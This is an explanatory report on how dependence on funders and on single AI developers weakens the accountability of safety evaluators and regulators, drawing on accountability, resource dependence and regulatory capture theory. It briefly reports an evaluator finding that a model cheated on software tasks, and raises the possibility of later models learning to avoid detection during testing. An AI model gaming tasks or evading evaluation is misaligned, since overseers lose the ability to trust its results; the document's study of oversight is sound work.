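# How dependence on outside funding or a single developer affects accountability for AI safety

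## Who checks AI developers, and what they need to do it

A small number of regulators, government testing institutes and private evaluators check the safety of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Much of the resources these bodies need comes from the developers, a few donors or other governments, and that dependence can affect what they examine, publish and enforce.

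A June 2026 case shows the problem on a small scale. METR (2026), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, reported that OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on software tasks more often than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication, and METR will need OpenAI's permission again to test the next model before release.

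According to METR, OpenAI checked METR's text only for confidential material, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the exercise as robust formal oversight or accountability.

### The parts of accountability

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Mark Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. People often use the word more loosely, as praise for good conduct, but Bovens wanted a narrower meaning that would let researchers check whether accountability is present. He was writing about European Union institutions, but the definition also fits companies fairly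 well.

The actor is the developer rather than the model, because the company decides what to train, how to test it and when to release it. A model can also do damage inside the company before any customer sees it. The forum, to which the developer answers, has to be a particular body. This is why Bovens does not count transparency alone as accountability. Publishing a system card (the document describing a new model's tests and risks) informs the public but does not make the developer answer to any particular body.

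Explanation would mean giving reasons as well as results, such as why the company judged a model safe enough to release or what it did after an incident. Whether the developer is *obliged* to give them is a harder question. Bovens allows the obligation to be informal or even self-imposed, as in voluntary audits, but excludes an actor that is free to offer whatever account it likes. Voluntary AI evaluation is hard to place in either category. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models and information. Each could leave silently at any point before approving the use of its non-public information, so readers could not tell from the report if a fifth company had started and withdrawn.

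Questioning means being able to follow up by asking for a log, interviewing an engineer or rerunning a test. Judgement means reaching a verdict the developer may dislike. Evaluators that depend on developers do sometimes reach such verdicts. In May 2026, METR reviewed the part of a risk report where Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low (METR, 2026). Although Anthropic had supplied non-public material for the review, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

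Finally, Bovens considers the possibility of consequences essential, even if nobody ever imposes them, because it separates being held to account from merely handing over information. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because ombudsmen often get results without any power to punish, and because the forum need not act itself. An audit office, for example, can expose waste and leave parliament to put pressure on the minister. An AI evaluator with no powers can play the same role if someone with powers reads its findings, or if bad publicity drives away the developer's customers. In both cases, the findings must reach someone outside the company.

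### Who does the checking

Regulators have the strongest formal powers. Some have statutory access, meaning a legal power to demand information or access to a model, and some can also fine a company or restrict its sales. The European Union has such powers over general-purpose models, but few other places do. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the rules of nineteen countries and the EU, none of which has a frontier developer of its own. Only 22 percent of the provisions it identifies were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions legally requires model developers to evaluate their models, and almost every evaluation body lacks the power to act on what it finds. The sample excludes the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are, so it is better evidence of how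 little power other governments have than of what a developer's home government could do.

California's Senate Bill 53 imposes duties on developers concerning "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents" for models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. But as of September 2026, no law anywhere required evaluation by a third party, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The EU's AI Act only recommends it. A developer with a legal duty to evaluate a model can therefore do all the evaluation itself.

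Safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models, usually without power to punish developers. The best known are the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They generally test unreleased models by agreement with the developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that testing by the two institutes found safety problems that developers fixed before release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists the UK institute among the outside evaluators of that model's alignment, or whether it behaves as its developers intend. But unless an institute has a legal right of access, a developer can refuse a test even if it agreed to an earlier one.

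Private evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research and the biology specialists SecureBio, cannot compel developers to do anything. They have only a pledge, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which six AI and chip companies signed at the White House on September 29, 2026. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* (2026) describes it as voluntary and nonbinding. The signatories promised, among other things, to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, but they did not give evaluators a right to insist on terms. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

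Evaluators can test a model without the developer's involvement if anyone can download its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen model evaluation reports going back to 2023, with twelve marked as partnerships with developers and three as having no company involvement. All three concern DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models with downloadable weights. An evaluator can also test a closed model after release, as METR occasionally does, but by then the public is already using it.

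Developers' own safety teams can see far more than any outsider and need nobody's permission to begin, but their employer decides what happens to their findings. Brundage and colleagues describe a structural conflict of interest in which these teams face pressure to narrow a review or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule. A safety team can hold a product group to account within the company, but not on behalf of the public. Brundage and colleagues do not count internal audit departments as independent, even those with some distance from the product teams.

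### The four resources

Checking a frontier developer takes money, expert staff, information, access to the developer's models, and enough computing power to use them. An overseer with plenty of one may still be unable to do this because it lacks another.

Money is the easiest need to quantify. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a limited audit lasting from several weeks to a few months costs $300,000 to $600,000, and that a longer, deeper one costs $1 million or more. Continuous access with specialised technical checks could cost several million dollars a year. They call these estimates loose and very uncertain. Governments usually pay for regulators and safety institutes, while private evaluators rely on donors, government contracts or fees from the developers they assess.

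Evaluators who refuse a developer's money still need access to its models. Evaluators usually test an unreleased model through an API, a software connection that lets them send it tasks and read its answers while it runs on computers the developer controls. The developer decides how much access to give. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a version labelled "railfree" and let it read the model's raw written reasoning. Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators get no more access than an ordinary user.

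The developer also decides how long evaluators have access to a model. METR (2026) had API access over 10 business days for its tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. SecureBio disclosed that it had agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra but received four. It cut the scope of its work to fit. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

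Evaluators tend to get computing power from the same developers that give them access to models. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but developers give it free tokens, the units of text by which they bill for model use. METR has disclosed that free use and access to non-public models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies. An evaluator can therefore be financially independent of a developer and still depend on it for most of what it needs to do the work.

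Evaluators also need information that they cannot get by querying a model, such as training methods, records of internal incidents, how staff monitor AI agents, and who approved a release and why. METR ran into this limit with GPT-5.6 Sol. It was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported the model's misbehaviour. But if a later model misbehaved less, it might have improved or it might have learned to avoid detection, and METR wrote that ordinary pre-release testing could not determine which. That would take deep access to the developer's internal systems. Some developers have begun to admit embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with access to such systems. However, these evaluators may not be able to publish everything they find. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that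 METR had found most informative.

Money only partly fixes the shortage of expert staff. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* (2026) reports that METR has struggled to hire enough researchers despite the funds it has raised. AI developers are a main source of people with the right experience. For example, METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind.

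Brundage and colleagues cite the shortage of expertise in government as a reason to leave most auditing to private organisations, under public supervision. They may be right, but several of them work for organisations that would do the auditing, and METR's difficulty hiring suggests that private organisations have the same shortage.

Even regulators with legal power over developers can still depend on outside experts who need those developers' cooperation. The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* (2026) reports that the European Commission has hired outside specialists, including METR, to help its regulators recognise signs of AI models evading human control. The Commission can make demands of developers that METR cannot, but it relies on METR to help interpret the responses, and METR needs the same developers' cooperation for much of its own work.

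### Independence in fact and in appearance

The US Government Accountability Office's (GAO) auditing standards split independence into two parts. Independence of mind, or independence in fact, means that no influence compromises the auditor's judgement. Independence in appearance means that a reasonable and informed outsider would see no circumstances that cast doubt on the auditor's independence of mind.

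Someone with ties to an AI developer can still take a public position that its investors would be unlikely to choose. Paul Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and on the committee that governs safety and security across OpenAI. He was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026 and still advises it. He also leads the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation work grew into METR. Yet Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that developers should probably slow down now, and estimates around a 50% chance of an AI takeover if they build as fast as they can.

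Outsiders can inspect whether an evaluator appears independent, so appearance gets most of the attention. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would provide embedded evaluators. Accenture already had a business relationship with another part of Anthropic, promoting Anthropic's AI tools to companies, and NPR found that neither firm's press release addressed the possible conflict. METR has disclosed that it works out of a research centre that also hosts staff from AI companies, and that some people on one evaluation had close personal relationships with such staff. Ties like these are hard to avoid because the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, but they worry that excluding every expert with shares would leave too few people to do the work.

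Evidence about independence in fact is much rarer, because it concerns what an evaluator considered writing and left out. METR provided some in its account of its four-company pilot, where it wrote that its need for good working relationships affected the design of the exercise and some of its judgement calls, including how hard it pushed back on redactions. It also sometimes held back unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and a careful evaluator might have cut those claims anyway, but a register of shareholdings or payments would not have revealed any of these choices.

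### Two kinds of dependence

An organisation is dependent when it needs a resource that another party controls and that is hard to get elsewhere. In AI safety, this happens in two main situations, which can overlap.

In one form of dependence, an organisation relies on money, computing power, model access or staff from a party it does not control. This is true of a safety institute that runs on a foreign government's grant and of an evaluator with two or three large donors. It can also be true of developers, when someone else pays for their safety research.

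The other kind of dependence is on a single developer. An evaluator that loses a grant can, with luck and time, replace it with another donor's, but only OpenAI can provide access to its unreleased models. To test them, an evaluator needs either the company's consent or a law that makes consent unnecessary. A government that has built its services or its testing around one company's models may find it just as hard to switch to another's.

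## How control of a resource becomes power

Resource dependence theory holds that whoever controls the resources an organisation needs can influence what it does. *The External Control of Organizations* (Pfeffer and Salancik, 1978) gave the theory its standard form, building on an older account of power between people and groups. The theory applies to all kinds of organisations and can be used to work out which supplier has the most influence over an evaluator. That supplier may not be the one that provides the most money.

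### Power as the other side of dependence

The sociologist Richard Emerson (1962) argued in *Power-Dependence Relations* that power is a property of the relation between two actors, not of a person, and defined it in terms of dependence. The same person may dominate one colleague and defer to another, so calling someone powerful means little without saying over whom.

B's dependence on A rises with how much B wants something that A can help or hinder, and falls with how easily B can get it some other way. A slow or expensive alternative reduces dependence less than a cheap one. A's power over B is the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome. Emerson's central claim is that the two are equal:

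*P*<sub>AB</sub> = *D*<sub>BA</sub>

A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. The same is true in reverse, so two actors can each have a great deal of power over the other. In one of Emerson's examples, a builder needs a loan, and his dependence on a lender grows with his desire for the house and shrinks if other lenders will also provide the money.

On this definition, A can have power over B without using it, and that power becomes visible only when A demands something that B would rather not do. METR's conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol came through OpenAI's review unchanged. This could have happened because OpenAI had little power over METR, or because it had a lot and chose not to use it. A better test is what METR would have lost by refusing a request from OpenAI.

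Power that comes from one matter can also be used in another. For example, a developer that controls an evaluator's access to models could use that control to influence what the evaluator's staff say about a proposed law.

Emerson's definition is less useful for explaining influence that needs no demand. METR, for example, held back unflattering claims without any developer having to ask. Emerson comes closer to describing this with his concept of cost reduction, in which the weaker party changes its values so that meeting the stronger party's demands hurts less. An evaluator might come to see heavy redaction as ordinary professional courtesy. Its staff would feel less strain but be just as exposed to the next demand.

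### What makes a resource matter

Pfeffer and Salancik applied this reasoning to organisations. In their account, dependence on a supplier grows with the importance of the resource, the supplier's discretion over it, and the lack of other suppliers.

A resource's importance depends partly on its size, meaning its share of everything the organisation takes in or sells. It also depends on how critical the resource is, meaning whether the organisation could keep functioning without it. Electricity is a small part of an office's costs, but most offices could not work without it. Financial accounts are a good guide to a resource's size but give little indication of how critical it is.

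Discretion means control over who gets a resource and how they use it. Owners usually have it, but a secretary who decides which visitors see the boss has it too, as does anyone who can make and enforce rules about the resource. A government that can order a developer to open its models to testing reduces the developer's discretion without owning the models.

Dependence can also change who has influence inside an organisation. Pfeffer and Salancik predicted that the people best able to deal with its most critical problems would gain power within it. Nienhüser (2008), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, gives the example of lawyers gaining power in a company when the law changes a great deal. In an evaluator that cannot work without access to developers' models, the equivalent would be the staff who get on best with developers. If those staff go on to choose the next director, developers' preferences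 could continue to influence the evaluator after any particular negotiation ends.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. An evaluator has a budget of $5 million a year from four donors, the largest of which gives $2 million. It plans ten reports a year on unreleased models, all made by the only developer that grants it access. The developer also provides free model use that would otherwise cost $100,000, or 2 percent of the evaluator's budget.

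A rough measure of the evaluator's dependence on a supplier is the share of its reports it would lose if the supplier withheld as much as it could:

dependence = *s* × *d* × (1 − *r*)

Here importance (*s*) is the share of the reports that need the resource, discretion (*d*) is the share of the resource that the supplier is free to withhold, and the availability of alternatives (*r*) is the share of the loss that the evaluator could replace elsewhere. Multiplying them is a simplification, because Emerson specified only whether need and alternatives raise or lower dependence, and left the exact formula to be settled by evidence.

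| Supplier and situation | *s* | *d* | *r* | Reports lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest donor | 0.4 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 of 10 |
| Developer, as the only source of access | 1 | 1 | 0 | 10 of 10 |
| Same developer, bound by contract to allow eight tests | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 2 of 10 |
| Same developer, after a second one grants access to its own models | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 2 of 10 |
| Same situation, counting only reports on the first developer | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 of 5 |

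The largest donor pays for four of the evaluator's ten reports. If that donor withdrew, the evaluator expects it could replace three-quarters of the grant from its reserves and other donors, and so lose only one report. Nobody else can supply the developer's unreleased models, so losing access to them would stop all ten. By this measure, the evaluator depends ten times as much on the developer as on the donor, although the donor's contribution is worth twenty times as much.

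This result depends on the donors acting separately. If the largest donor withdrew and the evaluator could replace none of its grant, the evaluator would lose four of its ten reports. Donors who always act together are in effect a single supplier, so if the other three withdrew as well, the evaluator would lose all ten.

Suppose a second developer also grants access, and the evaluator writes five reports on each company's models. If the first developer withdraws access, the evaluator loses five reports but has time to write three more on the second developer's models. The evaluator can keep working after a dispute with the first developer, so it can more easily refuse that developer's demands.

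But even if a second developer keeps the evaluator in business, the public still gets no report on the first developer's unreleased models. To report on them, the evaluator needs another route to those models, such as a partnership with a safety institute that has statutory access. The contract in the table also helps because it limits what the developer may withhold, and it doesn't require a new supplier. However, it works only if the evaluator can enforce it, and suing the developer might end the relationship anyway.

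### How a dependent organisation can respond

Pfeffer and Salancik describe many ways of coping with dependence. Davis and Cobb (2009), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, summarize the advice to managers as choosing the least constraining tactic that reduces dependence and uncertainty while preserving as much autonomy as possible. Evaluators could use a version of each tactic, but some would destroy the independence that makes an evaluator useful.

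An evaluator's simplest response to pressure is to comply, for instance by deleting a paragraph that the developer dislikes. But Nienhüser explains that others take successful pressure as a sign that more pressure will work, so the evaluator can expect requests for more changes next time.

An organisation can also avoid a demand without openly refusing it, by restricting information, giving the impression that it has already complied, or helping to set the criteria for judging compliance. An evaluator caught hiding things would damage its reputation, but it could reasonably set criteria. If the evaluator published a definition of confidential material before testing began, the developer would have to explain how any passage it wanted to remove met that definition.

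Finding more suppliers is standard practice in manufacturing, but for the reason the example shows, it works better for an evaluator's funding than for its access. Evaluators could also form a coalition, which Emerson distinguished from finding alternatives because its members deal with the stronger party as one actor. If every competent evaluator insisted on at least the 20 business days that the AEF-1 standard recommends for a test, a developer could not avoid this requirement by hiring a more accommodating evaluator.

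An organisation co-opts a supplier by giving it a stake in the organisation's survival, typically by offering one of the supplier's executives a seat on the board. The organisation gives up some control in return for support. An evaluator that co-opted a developer would immediately lose the appearance of independence, and perhaps later its actual independence. Even ordinary companies rarely co-opt suppliers this way now. Davis and Cobb report that by the 1990s executives tended to think it unwise to put a supplier on the board, because directors owe the company a legal duty of loyalty.

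A merger goes further by bringing the supplier inside the organisation. No evaluator could afford to buy a frontier developer, so in practice the developer would buy the evaluator. The evaluator's staff would then have much better access, but they would become another of the developer's internal safety teams.

An organisation that cannot improve its position by these means can turn to the state. Davis and Cobb mention a large property company in Michigan that persuaded the state legislature to pass a law preventing an unwanted takeover. An evaluator could similarly lobby for a law granting it access. Such a law would reduce the developer's discretion and, unlike co-opting or merging, leave the evaluator free to criticise. However, the evaluator would then depend on the government, which could repeal the law.

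### When both sides need each other

Developers also need evaluators, for example to reassure customers or regulators. Pfeffer and Salancik grouped such relations together as interdependence. In *Power imbalance, mutual dependence, and constraint absorption*, Casciaro and Piskorski (2005) argued that ambiguities in their theory had made it hard to test, and divided interdependence into two quantities. Power imbalance is the difference between how much each party depends on the other, and mutual dependence is the sum of the two dependences.

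Suppose, again with invented numbers, that on a scale of 0 to 10 an evaluator's dependence on a developer is 9 and the developer's dependence on the evaluator is 1. The imbalance is 8 and the mutual dependence is 10. A new law then requires an outside evaluation before release, and few evaluators are qualified to do one. The developer's dependence rises to 7, so the imbalance falls to 2 and the mutual dependence rises to 16. The evaluator needs the developer as much as before, but the developer now has more to lose from a dispute.

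Casciaro and Piskorski tested the distinction between mutual dependence and power imbalance on mergers and acquisitions between US public companies in different industries from 1985 to 2000. They found that mutual dependence drove mergers, while power imbalance was an obstacle to them. If organisations simply absorbed whatever constrained them, both would have made mergers more likely. Their explanation is that a weaker firm has good reason to merge, but the stronger firm would lose its advantage by agreeing. By the same reasoning, a developer with a large advantage over its evaluators has little incentive to sign a contract that guarantees them access, so the evaluators who most need that guarantee may be the least able to get it.

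An evaluator largely offers a developer legitimacy. Wry, Cobb and Aldrich (2013) write in *More than a Metaphor* that Pfeffer and Salancik thought legitimacy mattered mainly when the party conferring it also controlled valuable information or material resources. An evaluator's approval therefore gives it little power over a developer unless customers, insurers or regulators act on what the evaluator publishes.

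The developer's alternatives matter too. Emerson describes two children who take turns because they have only each other to play with. When a third child moves in and befriends just one of them, the one with the new friend needs the other less and slowly comes to dominate. A developer that brings in a second evaluator gains the same kind of advantage over the first, even if it has good reasons for wanting another opinion.

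Mutual dependence can benefit both parties. Gulati and Sytch (2007) used fieldwork and a survey to study two large US car makers' dealings with their suppliers. The car makers got better results from relationships in which the two sides depended more on each other, partly because they worked together more and exchanged better information. Having the upper hand over a supplier made a car maker's results worse. Piskorski and Casciaro found a similar pattern in the profit rates of American industries from 1977 to 1992. When mutual dependence is high enough, the stronger party can end up worse off than it would be with an equal partner, because it gets a larger share of a much smaller gain.

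These findings suggest that a developer may gain by not exploiting its power over an evaluator, but a close relationship between them risks weakening oversight. Gulati and Sytch cite psychological research in which people who depended heavily on a relationship tended to interpret their partner's ambiguous behaviour favourably. This habit may help a car maker and its supplier avoid needless arguments, but it might lead an evaluator to accept too readily that a developer lost records by accident.

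### How well the theory has held up

Researchers have cited the theory far more often than they have tested it. Wry and colleagues examined 1,772 articles in 29 leading journals that cited *The External Control of Organizations*. They classed 1,442 as ceremonial, meaning that the articles mentioned the book without engaging with the theory, and 88 as tests. The tests broadly supported the theory, though results on boards of directors were mixed.

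The largest synthesis of the evidence is more favourable than those numbers. In *Synthesizing and Extending Resource Dependence Theory*, Drees and Heugens combined 157 tests and confirmed that organisations respond to dependence by merging or by forming alliances, joint ventures and shared directorships. These arrangements tended to make the organisations more autonomous and more legitimate. After the US adopted stricter guidelines on mergers between competitors, they found, companies turned to less regulated arrangements such as alliances. Rules that close off one form of influence over evaluators might similarly lead developers to use another. For example, a developer that could no longer pay evaluators might offer them more free computing power.

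Fewer studies examine whether dependent organisations do what their suppliers want, although this question matters more for oversight. Nienhüser summarises several. Pfeffer (1972) found that Israeli managers were more willing to meet government demands if a larger share of their companies' sales went to the state, although the demands in the survey were hypothetical. Salancik (1979) found that firms more dependent on government contracts responded more to official demands for equal treatment of women. Both studies concern dependence on a customer, so they provide only indirect evidence about evaluators.

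Dependent organisations can also have power over their funders. Provan, Beyer and Kruytbosch (1980) studied charities that received money from United Way, an umbrella organisation. According to Nienhüser, charities had more power over United Way if they had stronger ties to the local elite and to other member charities, and if demand for their services was higher. An evaluator that regulators and journalists rely on might similarly be able to resist pressure from a large donor.

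Nienhüser considers the theory well confirmed overall but notes that the effects are often very weak. Much of the supporting work came from Pfeffer, Salancik and their associates, and journals are reluctant to publish null results. The organisation theorist Lex Donaldson objected that companies may merge to save money rather than to gain power, and that the merger studies measured trade between industries, not power. Nienhüser accepts this criticism of the merger studies but thinks other research shows that power matters.

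Davis and Cobb also note that the early evidence compared whole industries, so it might not apply to individual firms. Pfeffer and Salancik reported that competitors shared directors more often in some industries than in others, but US law has banned competitors from sharing directors since 1914. The apparent overlap probably arose because the data grouped together companies that did not compete, such as makers of drugs, soap and paint.

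According to Nienhüser, Pfeffer and Salancik explain fairly clearly when one organisation will try to influence another, but offer no systematic account of when the target will comply and when it will resist. For judging evaluators, this is the theory's most serious weakness. Pfeffer and Salancik come closest to such an account with a list of ten conditions that favour compliance. Several concern the resource, such as whether it is critical and whether there are other suppliers. Others concern the demand. Compliance is more likely when the supplier can see whether the organisation has done what it asked, and when complying would not conflict with the demands of others the organisation depends on.

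Both conditions apply to AI evaluation. A developer that reads a report before publication can see whether the evaluator has softened a passage, but a donor who reads only the final version cannot. If donors insist on candour and might leave without it, however, the evaluator risks harm whether it gives in to the developer or resists. Wry and colleagues consider such conflicting demands the most distinctive idea in the original theory and complain that later researchers neglected it, mostly studying organisations in pairs. Research on the stronger side has a similar gap. Crook, Craighead and Autry (2017), in *Hold Back or Held Back?*, observe that scholars understand less about when powerful firms should not, or cannot, use their advantage. Researchers can therefore use the theory to identify an evaluator under heavy pressure from a developer, but they need evidence about the evaluator's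 decisions to show whether it gave way.

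## Regulatory capture and how to recognise it

Researchers who study regulatory capture face a similar problem in telling whether a regulator has given way to the companies it oversees. Capture occurs when an industry, by its own action, steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own interests. Depending on an industry for information or staff is therefore not capture in itself, and neither is a bad rule that the industry did not influence.

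### Why an industry might want regulation

The best-known theory of capture comes from the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry usually acquires its regulation, which then operates mainly for the industry's benefit. He never used the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, but the idea has become closely identified with him.

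A government, unlike a company, can compel people to do things. Stigler listed four favours an industry might seek from this power: cash subsidies, barriers to new competitors, measures affecting related products (butter producers would like the state to suppress margarine), and price-fixing. He thought industries often preferred barriers to cash because newcomers would claim a share of any subsidy. His example was the US quota on oil imports, which cost the country at least $5 billion a year. By his figures, the industry would have found $2.5 billion in cash just as attractive if existing refiners had not had to share it with new ones.

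Consumers lose to producers despite greatly outnumbering them. Stigler's explanation, which ProMarket (2021) traces to the economist Mancur Olson, is that a few producers with a lot at stake find it easier to organise than millions of consumers who each lose a little.

Stigler tested his theory on the weight limits that US states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways wanted low limits because trucks competed with them on short journeys, while farmers who owned trucks wanted high ones. For four-wheel trucks, limits were higher in states where farms had more trucks, rail journeys were longer and roads were better. Together these three factors explained about half of the variation between states. For six-wheel trucks they explained only about a quarter, and the effect of road quality was not statistically significant. Protecting weak roads from heavy trucks also serves the public interest,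 so the results do not show that private interests alone determined the limits.

In Sam Peltzman's *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976), officials weigh competing interests and do not always side with business. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, explain that the rise of powerful consumer groups had led economists to take this broader view. An official who needs support from both consumers and companies has a reason to give something to each. A weak rule on AI could therefore be a compromise between several groups rather than a favour to one.

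### How a firm can buy silence

Peltzman's model assumed everyone had complete information, but an agency is often powerful because it knows something the legislature does not. Laffont and Tirole built their 1991 model around this advantage.

The three parties in the model are a monopoly firm, an agency and Congress. Congress covers the firm's costs but cannot tell whether the firm's technology is cheap or expensive. A firm with cheap technology can therefore pretend its technology is expensive and keep some of the extra payment.

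Congress relies on the agency to learn about the firm's technology. The agency sometimes finds hard evidence and sometimes finds nothing. It cannot forge evidence, but it can hide what it has found and report that it found nothing. Because Congress cannot tell whether such a report is true, the firm has a reason to pay the agency to stay silent.

Some of the payment's value disappears on the way. A cash bribe exposes both sides to prosecution, and an official would usually prefer money to an expensive dinner. If hiding the evidence is worth Δ to the firm, and giving the agency 1 unit of benefit costs the firm 1 + λ, the most that the agency can receive is:

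largest inducement = Δ / (1 + λ)

Suppose that the agency's silence is worth 100 to the firm and that the firm must spend 1.25 for the agency to receive 1. The firm will spend up to 100, so the agency can receive up to 100 / 1.25 = 80. Congress must offer the agency at least 80 for reporting the evidence. If it offered only 70, the firm could spend 90 to give the agency 72 and still gain 10.

Even a reward of 80 saves Congress 20 if it would otherwise overpay the firm by 100. Congress pays the reward only when the agency produces evidence. If that happened in one review out of four, the average cost would be 20 per review.

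Congress can also reduce the reward it needs to offer. Stricter rules on gifts and jobs might force the firm to spend 2 for the agency to receive 1, which would lower the necessary reward to 50. Or Congress could make hiding the evidence less valuable to the firm. If it were worth only 40, a reward of 32 would be enough at the original exchange rate.

Laffont and Tirole concluded that Congress would respond to the threat of capture by reducing what interest groups have at stake. For example, it can reimburse more of the firm's actual costs, so that the firm gains less from its private information. But this gives the firm less reason to cut costs, so the public can pay more because of the risk of capture even if the firm never bribes anyone.

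Laffont and Tirole considered the hope of a future job in the industry a more common inducement for regulators than cash, which firms seldom offer. They also listed friendships, political contributions and a firm's willingness not to criticise the agency in public.

Continued access to AI models could serve the same purpose. The following illustration uses invented numbers and is not from Laffont and Tirole. An evaluator finds a danger that would delay a model's release, and silence is again worth 100 to the developer. The developer offers no money, but the evaluator expects access to the next model only if it leaves the finding out. That access is worth 60 to the evaluator, and providing it uses staff time and computing power worth 3 to the developer. Someone would have to offer the evaluator at least 60 to make reporting the finding worthwhile.

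The necessary reward of 60 is less than the 80 in the cash example, but access costs the developer much less to provide than cash. Suppose the finding is minor, and silence is worth only 5 to the developer. The developer could get at most 4 to the evaluator in cash, so a reward of 4 would be enough to protect the finding. With access, the developer can still spend 3 on something worth 60 to the evaluator, so the necessary reward is still 60. Access can therefore buy silence on small matters that would not justify a cash bribe. The developer may not need to make the offer if the evaluator can guess it.

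The model also requires someone to pay for honesty. Laffont and Tirole give this role to Congress, which they assume pursues the public's welfare, though they admit this is an oversimplification. A private evaluator may have nobody in that role. Its closest substitute is a reputation for candour, which helps only if its donors or clients value candour enough to make up for the access it loses by being candid.

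### Capture without a bribe

An industry can also influence a regulator without offering it anything. In 2010 the law professor Wendy Wagner described one way this happens, which she called information capture. According to *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), she argued that participants with more resources gain an advantage by submitting large amounts of technical information. US agencies must consider the comments they receive on a proposed rule, and a company with many engineers and lawyers can submit more material than a small charity can answer, even if all of it is true.

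Companies can also gain an advantage by giving regulators too little information. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, include this in their broader definition of information capture. One of their examples is OpenAI's decision to disclose less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. In Laffont and Tirole's model, the agency hides evidence from Congress. Here the firm hides it from the agency, so paying the agency to report what it knows would not help.

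Cultural capture works through officials' relationships and sense of identity. The legal scholar James Kwak (2013), who studied financial regulation, argued that regulators are more likely to adopt the views of people they see as part of their own group, people in their social networks, and people they consider higher in status than themselves. A regulator who regularly plays golf with an industry's executives might come to share their views without noticing any pressure.

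Cultural capture is hard to distinguish from ordinary persuasion, because people with high status in an industry often do know more. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a hearing with a cryptocurrency exchange. The exchange had hired former senior officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime, and they gave Congress useful expert information mixed with points that suited the company. A legislator who agreed with the officials probably could not have told whether he or she was learning from their experience or deferring to their status.

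### What would prove capture

People allege capture much more often than they prove it. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) compares many of these allegations to a murder case in which neighbours heard the victim arguing with his son. The argument makes the son a reasonable suspect but is not enough to convict him.

Their standard of proof has three parts. An investigator must say what the public interest required, in terms that others can challenge; show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted; and show that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused it.

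Some famous evidence falls short of this standard. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission, predicting that the commission would increasingly take the railways' view. Scholars have often cited his letter as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only what one interested observer expected, not what the commission did.

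In 1992 the economist Kip Viscusi observed that large firms had stopped asking for changes to US limits on cotton dust in workplaces once they complied with them. He presumed this was because the cost of complying kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss object that the limits might also have lasted because of inertia, broad public support or the difficulty of changing any US policy. Evidence that an incumbent benefits from a rule therefore doesn't show that the incumbent obtained it.

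An example from AI policy involves Cédric O, France's former digital minister, who became a shareholder in and adviser to the French AI company Mistral, according to *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026). Two of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed said that he then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would exempt Mistral from requirements. This is good evidence of intent and action, but proving capture would also require showing that his lobbying helped change the law and that the change harmed the public. Someone who thinks Europe benefits from freely available models might reasonably dispute the harm.

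By the same standard, showing that a developer had captured an evaluator would require evidence of what a sound report should have contained, how the published version moved towards the developer's preferences, and what the developer did to cause this. METR's decision to hold back some unflattering claims would not meet this standard, because METR did not say that any developer had asked it to. Dependence can therefore weaken oversight without amounting to capture, and people who look only for capture would miss this.

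### The evidence on AI policy

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with experts on AI policy, including one group interview. The interviewees came from government, research and civil society, and most were in the United States. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a company that developed general-purpose models.

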